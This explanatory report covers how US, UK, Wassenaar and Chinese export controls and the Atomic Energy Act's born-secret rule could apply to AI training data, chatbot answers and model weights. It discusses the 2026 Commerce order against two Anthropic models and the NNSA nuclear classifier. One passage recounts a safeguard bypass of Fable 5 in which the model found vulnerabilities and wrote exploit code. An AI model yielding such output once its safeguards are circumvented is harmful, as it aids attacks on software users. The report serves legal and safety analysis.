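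The ITAR now exempts sending and storing unclassified technical data if it stays encrypted end to end and meets certain other conditions. This exemption could cover backups, but probably not a training run in Ireland, because a program has to decrypt the text before a model can learn from it.

A company that crawls billions of pages will rarely know that it has a particular manual. The Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR, reserves criminal penalties for willful violations, so ignorance offers real protection from them. But the State Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. It wrote in 2016 that when a violation involves several parties, it would weigh how much each was to blame. A developer with a sensible screening process would presumably fare better than one that had ignored a warning.

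### Hosting the corpus for download

Putting the corpus on a public website carries the clearest risk, because it closely resembles what Defense Distributed did in 2013. If the State Department was right that posting technical data where foreigners can download it is an export, the host needs a license for the manual, even if it is a tiny part of the dataset. The host could argue that the manual was already in the public domain or that the licensing requirement violates free speech rights.

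Under the 2015 proposal, a host's liability would have depended on whether it knew the release was unauthorized. The Department of State wrote then that spreading publicly available technical data without that knowledge "is not an export-controlled event". A host that did not know could cite this as evidence of how officials see such cases, although the proposed rule never took effect. A letter from the department would weaken the host's position considerably, because leaving the manual online after that would be a knowing act. The host could then remove the manual from its own copy of the dataset but not from copies that others had downloaded.

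Posting a document on an open website is one way to publish it under the EAR, so a host's upload could end export control of the document, unless a marking on it counts as a restriction. Machine-ready gun files are the exception. A public dataset of crawled code that contained one could still need a license, even if other websites already offered the same file. If cleaning had cut the file into fragments, it might no longer be machine-ready and could fall outside the exception.

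### Giving foreign staff access

A developer that never moves or publishes its corpus can still make a deemed export by showing the manual to a foreign employee in the United States. The ITAR treats this as an export to every country where the employee holds or has held citizenship, or has permanent residency. Commerce considers only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so showing the manual to the same employee may require permission under one set of rules and not the other.

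Giving a foreign engineer a login is not by itself an export. The law firm Steptoe highlighted the department's September 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access to technical data is not a release". An engineer who can open any of 400 million documents but never opens the manual has not received it. If the engineer reads the manual, an export has taken place, and whoever gave the engineer access is responsible for it.

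Running a training job is harder to classify because the program reads every document, but the engineer who started it may not see any of them. The definition of "release" covers inspections that reveal technical data to a foreign person, which does not seem to include running a job without viewing the documents. It also covers written exchanges of technical data, which might include an engineer copying the whole corpus to a laptop.

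People who check samples of the corpus by hand, including those who review what a filter has removed, are the most likely to open a restricted page. Once a developer knows the manual is there, it can lock the file and limit who reviews it. A developer can hardly apply for a license for a document it hasn't found, but it can commit a civil violation without knowing the document is there. Whether the finished weights or a chatbot's answers are also exports is a separate question.

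### Rules outside the United States

Many countries base their export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. Each member applies the lists through its own law. Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, explains how these controls might apply to AI. They generally exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. They cover other information only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions.

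Some pages of a manual could meet the "required" test while others do not. Settings that give a radar its controlled range might meet it, but instructions for washing the vehicle would not.

Brockmann writes that training data could count as controlled technical data, but that raw data does not by itself enable a military capability. The more developers select and label data for a purpose, the easier it is to show that the data is required for a controlled item. By this reasoning, a general web crawl would not be controlled as a whole, but a curated set of missile maintenance records might be. A leaked manual inside the crawl could still meet the test by itself, because the unrelated pages around it do not change what it reveals.

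According to Brockmann, some members also interpret the criteria for software more strictly than others, and authorities struggle to detect transfers of data. He warns that controlling every widely useful dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

British law follows the Wassenaar wording closely. The Export Control Order 2008 treats technology as in the public domain if it is available without restriction on further dissemination, apart from restrictions that arise only from copyright. Unlike the ITAR, it does not list specific channels, so an open website can qualify. A leaked document that still carries a restrictive marking raises the same doubt as under the EAR. This may matter little for the Challenger 2 pages, because they were also classified and other laws also protect them.

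The UK generally controls sending technology abroad but not showing it to a foreign national in the UK, unless weapons of mass destruction are involved. A developer in London therefore has less reason than one in California to worry about which staff can open the training corpus. China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American approach because it covers Chinese citizens and organizations that provide controlled items, including related technical data, to foreign people or organizations.

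US export rules also apply to American technical data after it leaves the country. The ITAR requires authorization to send the data from one foreign country to another, or to pass it to a new user within the same country. A British company that downloaded a US dataset and shared it with a French partner could comply with British law and still breach the ITAR if the dataset contained even one controlled American manual.

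## Controlled information in model outputs and the 2026 order against Anthropic

A developer that never shares its training corpus can still send controlled information abroad in a chatbot's answers. The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, tested whether public models produce such information. It described the test in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* and argued that developers may already be legally responsible for the answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of two Anthropic models as an export, regardless of what the answers contained.

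### The institute's test

The institute worked with an expert who had analyzed for the State Department whether the ITAR covered particular items. They asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of equipment on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of military items, and assessed whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model produced such information in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around any safeguards, so a more determined user might have obtained more.

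The institute calls this a proof of concept, not a benchmark. Its article does not give the number of questions or the share of answers that qualified, so the results do not distinguish a model that produced controlled information once from one that did so constantly. The institute also kept the categories secret so that people could not use them as a guide to evading the rules. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the test.

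Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were accurate. This affects both the legal conclusion and the practical risk. A plausible but wrong dimension isn't required to make or operate anything, so it may not be technical data. An expert who judged answers by their subject and level of detail could mistake a made-up one for technical data.

### Whether the answers were memorized

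The test can't show whether any model had memorized a restricted document. The expert judged what the answers contained, and the institute doesn't describe comparing them with the models' training data. An answer could have come from a lawfully published document, a leaked manual, or the model's own synthesis. The table shows why the source matters, assuming the information is accurate and detailed enough to meet the legal definitions.

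| Source of the answer | Under the ITAR | Under the EAR | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully published document | Not controlled | Not controlled | Nothing needed |
| Leaked manual on an open website | Probably controlled | Unclear if the manual has a restrictive marking | Remove copies before training |
| Synthesis from public sources | Probably controlled if the result is new | Probably controlled if the result is new | Filter the topic or check the answers |

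Removing leaked manuals before training would therefore help only if the models had reproduced them. The institute emphasizes synthesis but gives no example of a tested answer that the model could not have reproduced from its training data.

Researchers could investigate this by asking the same questions of a model whose training data is public, then searching the data for the answers. An accurate answer that appeared nowhere in the data would suggest that the model had synthesized it. But models with public training data are usually weaker than the leading commercial ones, so their failure to synthesize an answer would not show that a commercial model had memorized it.

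### The argument that developers are exporters

The institute's legal argument begins with the definitions of "technical data" in the ITAR and "technology" in the EAR. Both depend on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. The institute points out that a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which also discusses controls on weights and access, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar point about the EAR. Its definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so it arguably covers model outputs.

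This is the most convincing part of the argument, but it is weaker for answers that only gather public facts in one place, because a developer could argue that those facts remain public however a model arranges them. It would be harder to argue that a design value is public if the model calculated it and nobody had published it.

Someone must also have exported the information. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" sending an item abroad, while the ITAR use the word without defining it. The institute reasons that a foreign user who asks a question is the recipient, so the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access. It considers this the most defensible reading for closed models whose developer also runs the service.

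A company could object that it does not determine what it sends, because a chatbot's user picks the subject and the company may never learn what the answer contained. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, knows which parts it ships. The institute replies that the company decides who can use the model and which safeguards it has. That seems enough to make it the exporter when a foreign customer uses the company's own chatbot. This is less clear when another business builds a product on the model, because the two companies then share control. If an American user emails an answer to a colleague in France, the user seems to be the exporter for that second transfer.

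Another objection comes from BIS's guidance on cloud computing. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A chatbot is a kind of cloud software, so the opinions help a developer whose foreign users receive ordinary answers. They help little if an answer contains controlled information, because the answer then transfers technology.

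The institute adds that civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. But strict liability does not establish who the exporter was. Since the State Department considers how much each party was to blame, a developer with good safeguards could be in violation and still have a strong case for a small penalty.

Finally, the institute argues that a chatbot's answer does not count as publication under the exemptions for public information, because it goes to one person. This matters only for information that was not already public, since a company can repeat a published figure in private without making it controlled again.

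Few people would know to ask the same question, and the model might answer each of them differently, which weakens a developer's possible argument that anyone with an account could ask it. Under the EAR, a user who posted the answer on an open website would probably publish it, so the same text could be controlled when the user received it and exempt once posted. Under the ITAR, posting it would not have the same effect without official approval. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the First Amendment may also protect some outputs, so a court might limit these rules even if the institute reads them correctly.

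### Checking answers before users see them

If the institute is right, a developer would have to decide, before sending each answer, whether it was controlled. That decision normally takes an expert hours, and it also depends on who receives the answer. In the institute's example, the same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, might be a deemed export if a South African received it in the United States, and might be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and hide their location. Refusing every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would be simpler, but it would block much lawful research, and foreign competitors would not have to refuse those questions.

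Models may be able to do part of this work. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gave Claude Opus 4.8 product descriptions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model did well at finding the right export category, and it identified an AI circuit board from a picture alone. However, the test used a small set of one-off questions, and some descriptions contained hints such as the exact thresholds in the rules. IAPS considers any error unacceptable in official classification and says checking an answer takes as much effort as producing it. A classifier would also need to know whether the information was already public and who was asking.

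### Weights that hold a restricted document

Export rules could also apply to a model's weights, on two separate grounds. Commentators often discuss only one, the model's own importance as a technology. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. The rule would have applied to those weights even if the training data had contained no controlled information.

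The other possible ground is that the weights contain a controlled document. The ITAR's definition of a defense article, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 22*, includes technical data "recorded or stored in any physical form" and "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data". "Models" here presumably means physical models. But if a language model has memorized a restricted manual, the State Department could argue that any drive holding the weights also stores the manual. The Munich court accepted similar reasoning about song lyrics under German copyright law.

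A developer could reply that weights reveal nothing until someone runs the model with a suitable prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a comparable rule in the EAR. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of extracting a manual would not by itself make the weights technical data. The analogy is imperfect because the exclusion covers only object code released inside the United States. Extraction can also be much easier than reverse engineering, as when Llama 3.1 70B produced a whole novel when given the book's first few words.

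Lawyers outside the United States have suggested tests that depend on what a model can convey. The British barristers' chambers 3PB argues in *AI and Intellectual Property* that a model is controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for a controlled item. The Canadian law firm Lavery writes in *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls* that training on controlled technical information is risky if users can get the model to regurgitate or combine it. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, written for US defense companies, lists model weights among the things that might be technical data.

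On this approach, the ease of extraction would matter a great deal. A model that recited a complete manual when given its title would differ little from a file containing the manual. But if a model needed 50 tokens of the manual as a prompt, and then had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the next 50, it would reveal almost nothing to someone who didn't already have the manual. No agency appears to have said at what point between these two cases controls would start to apply.

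If the weights of an open-weight model counted as ITAR technical data, posting them for download would resemble Defense Distributed's posting of its gun files, and the developer would need a license. Under the EAR, releasing the weights to everyone might instead count as publication and end control, while sending the same file privately to one foreign company would still be an export. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them.

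### Foreign staff and safety testers

Employees often use models before the public does. These internal versions may be more capable than the released ones and may lack some of their safeguards. The institute argues that if a foreign employee in California gets an answer containing controlled information from one, the company may have made a deemed export. As with a training corpus, access alone would not count as a deemed export.

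The deemed export rule could affect many staff. Lawfare reported that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading AI companies were born abroad. The share covered by the rule must be smaller, since the rule exempts immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents.

Safety testers are the people most likely to see controlled information in a model's answers, because they look for it. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best experts are foreign nationals. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how one round of testing could require several permissions, because testers share prompts, answers and reports. Each permission can take a month or more to get, while companies want to finish testing within weeks.

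The EAR are easier to comply with here. Under them, companies don't need a license to share certain biological technology with people from the Australia Group, 43 mostly allied countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia exclude biological agents, so a British tester would need authorization to see ITAR-controlled results. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

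A company can reduce these risks with a technology control plan, which universities and defense contractors already use. The institute suggests that an AI company's plan include logs of internal model use, staff screening and training, and regular audits. The logs would at least let the company find out afterward which employee had received an answer containing controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to create narrow exemptions for approved safety testing.

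### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

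Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The dispute concerned what the models could do, not documents they had memorized. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model was therefore analyzing material it was given, so removing restricted documents from its training data would not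 have prevented this.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic tested several weaker models and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

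On June 26 the department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

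### The legal basis for the order

The letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the EAR, lets BIS require a particular company to get a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can impose this requirement by letter, without first publishing a rule, and has used similar letters to restrict chip sales.

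Critics found problems with both. The military intelligence provision concerns specific countries, but the order applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown also noted that technology must be necessary or required for some other item, and the letter did not identify one. Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

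The biggest dispute was over whether using a model is an export. A user gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. It suggested that Commerce might point to distillation, in which a foreign company could use a large number of answers to train its own model. But BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and most users never attempt distillation. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

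Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Anthropic negotiated, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

The order gives the institute's theory only limited support. Commerce held the company that ran the models responsible for foreign users' access, as the institute had proposed for outputs, but it did not say that any particular answer was controlled. Rozenshtein's argument about outputs could justify a penalty for an answer that contained controlled information, but it would not easily justify blocking all the harmless answers as well.

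Officials would also have to decide whether it matters that the same help is available elsewhere. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts controls based on the extra risk a model creates with controls based only on whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic relied on the first view when it pointed to weaker models that could do the same thing. A developer whose model recited a manual could argue similarly if the manual had been on hobbyist sites for years. That would be a good argument that the model added little harm, but the ITAR might still cover the manual.

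Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department appears to have issued guidance on controlled information in model outputs as of early December 2026. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns chips and the data centers that rent out their computing power. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

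## The Progressive case and nuclear information that stays secret in public

Under export law, a developer can often argue that the information in a model's answer was already public. That argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act makes Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists. A fact posted on an open website can still be Restricted Data, and so can a new fact that someone works out from public sources. If this "born secret" rule applies to language models, a model trained only on lawful text could produce Restricted Data.

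### From polite requests to a lawsuit

Congress created the rule in 1946. An early draft of the law would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only related technical information. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that lawmakers found the two hard to separate. The final version controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

The Act forbids people to share Restricted Data without authorization, but not to generate it. Someone without a security clearance, however, might not be allowed to keep what they had worked out. For decades the government enforced these rules by asking for voluntary cooperation. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished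 copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment at the commission's request.

Quist knew of only one case in which the government sued a private party that refused. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", to check its technical accuracy. Morland had no access to classified documents and drew on public sources and interviews. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

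### The argument about combining known facts

According to the district court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that an earlier disclosure was not decisive, because the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other countries either had it already or could get it.

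Judge Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on March 26. He found the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. He also gave weight to the author's skill in recognizing which public information was relevant. People now use language models for this kind of work.

But Warren also concluded that the article contained important concepts that he could not find in public. His decision therefore doesn't directly address a text that only arranges public facts in a new way. That would be the hardest case for the government, and chatbots probably produce such texts often.

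The injunction was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume such orders to be unconstitutional. Warren believed it was the first of its kind against a publication in the country's history. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, which a court could correct later, but wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide.

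Warren also had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. He pointed out that the history described events at least three years old and that no specific statute covered it.

No higher court reviewed this reasoning. Other newspapers published the information during the case, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's page *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on October 1, and its entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), only records the dismissal. Publication elsewhere had made the injunction pointless, but it had not formally declassified the information.

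### Applying the Act to models

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue that the Act may well cover AI. They write that a chatbot that gave instructions for a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law.

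The argument goes further for open-weight models. If nuclear information is embedded in the weights and the public can retrieve it, the weights themselves, or at least those that hold the information, might be born secret. If the model is closed and its developer can block answers that reveal the information, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

This distinction is hard to find in the statute. Restricted Data is "all data" on certain subjects, and although a filter can keep the data from reaching anyone outside the company, the weights still hold it. A closed model that had memorized a weapon design would seem to contain Restricted Data just as an open-weight one would, although only the open-weight developer would be giving it to the public. This stricter reading is awkward, because the company's own engineers might then need security clearances to work on their model.

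How the model got the information could also matter. By regulation, privately generated information can be classified as Restricted Data only through a written decision from the top of the Energy Department, which first made one in June 2001, for a laser process for separating isotopes. A design that a company's model worked out itself would probably need such a decision, but a government document that a model had memorized would not, since it was Restricted Data before the crawler found it. The Act may not support this requirement because, as Quist explains, it gives the government the power to declassify Restricted Data but not to determine that information belongs in the category. A developer could still rely on the regulation, which Zhang and Henderson's post does not discuss.

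If the Act covers models, it may also limit how states can regulate them. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have made developers liable for mass-casualty events involving nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already override such state rules where they concern nuclear weapons.

### What the government would have to prove

Producing Restricted Data is a violation only if the person who communicates it intends to injure the United States, or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the country or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

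Zhang and Henderson think this requirement would be easy to meet. In their reading, Warren took the editors' reason to believe for granted once he found the article harmful. They add that AI companies have publicly predicted such dangers. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The facts of the 1979 case make it look harder to prove that an AI developer had the required knowledge. Before the government sued, department officials had phoned and met the editors and told them that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. The editors also knew exactly what they were about to print. A developer that has published a general warning about future models doesn't know that a particular answer contains a secret, and usually nobody at the company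 reads the answer before the user does. That would change if officials told the developer that its model was producing Restricted Data and the developer kept the model online. Treating general warnings as proof of knowledge would also give companies a reason to stop publishing them.

*The Progressive* is weak precedent. Warren was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so he had to decide only whether the government was reasonably likely to win, and he concluded that publication "would likely constitute a violation". Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that his ruling does not bind other courts.

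A court today would also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects what the government wanted to stop. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it probably protects text that people create with a model, but probably not the model's weights. To suppress protected text in advance, the government would normally have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test. A chatbot's loose summary of published histories almost certainly would not meet it. If Mark and Scher are right about weights, an order against releasing a model would be easier to defend than the order against the magazine.

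The rule against prior restraint does not by itself protect anyone from prosecution after publication. But prosecuting a developer would not delete the copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Officials could prevent the release only if they knew beforehand what the model could produce.

### Testing Claude in a classified setting

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. The pilot program also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings.

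A company can't do this testing properly by itself. Models produce convincing but false technical details, so a tester has to know the right answer to tell a dangerous response from a wrong one. For weapon design, many of the right answers are Restricted Data, which the company's staff generally may not see. Outside experts who once had access can't share the answers either. If NNSA staff graded Claude's responses publicly, they would reveal a secret each time they marked one correct. Results are also hard to publish, because a report that a certain model had produced Restricted Data would show people where to find it.

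Because of the secrecy, outsiders don't know how many questions the NNSA asked, whether Claude got any right, or whether any correct answers came from a memorized document or from combining information across sources.

### The 2025 classifier

After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To test the classifier without using customers' chats, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked that the labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts.

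Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These figures reveal roughly what the test contained. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt:

*share of prompts that were harmful = overall error rate ÷ miss rate = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%*

The 300 prompts therefore included about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones, none of which it flagged. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to nearly 4 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

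That uncertainty matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. As with filters for training data, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate could produce far more mistaken flags than correct ones.

The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic started using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. During news events in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

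The classifier detects conversations that look like attempts to develop a weapon. It does not check whether Claude's answer is Restricted Data, so the 96 percent figure does not measure how much secret information the model holds.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the promise behind the classifier "security theater". She argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good argument against the idea that Claude might recite a secret document, unless one of the few that have turned up online got into its training data. It is less convincing for synthesis, since Morland worked without classified documents and still alarmed the government. The only known tests of whether a model can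 do what Morland did are secret.

Zhang and Henderson raise a different doubt, that restricting information may be the wrong tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They write that governments might then do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon. Warren had similarly noted in 1979 that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people, regardless of what a magazine prints.

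### Developments in 2026

The partnership has been in doubt since February 27, 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. At the time, Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

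Neither side appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear tests continued. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists evaluations of chemical and biological risks but none of nuclear risks. The omission doesn't show that the tests ended, because Anthropic had not published the earlier results either.

OpenAI's best-known arrangement with the weapons laboratories uses its models to help with the laboratories' research, not to check whether the public versions give away secrets. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. OpenAI describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The National Security Agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing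 models, but its deputy director would not say which companies take part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Zhang and Henderson had asked the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises born-secret questions, and to give smaller developers a regular way to have their models evaluated. As of early December 2026, the Energy Department does not appear to have published such thresholds or said whether a model's weights can be Restricted Data. A small company preparing to release an open-weight model would have to find an official willing to test it, and might not be allowed to learn the detailed results.
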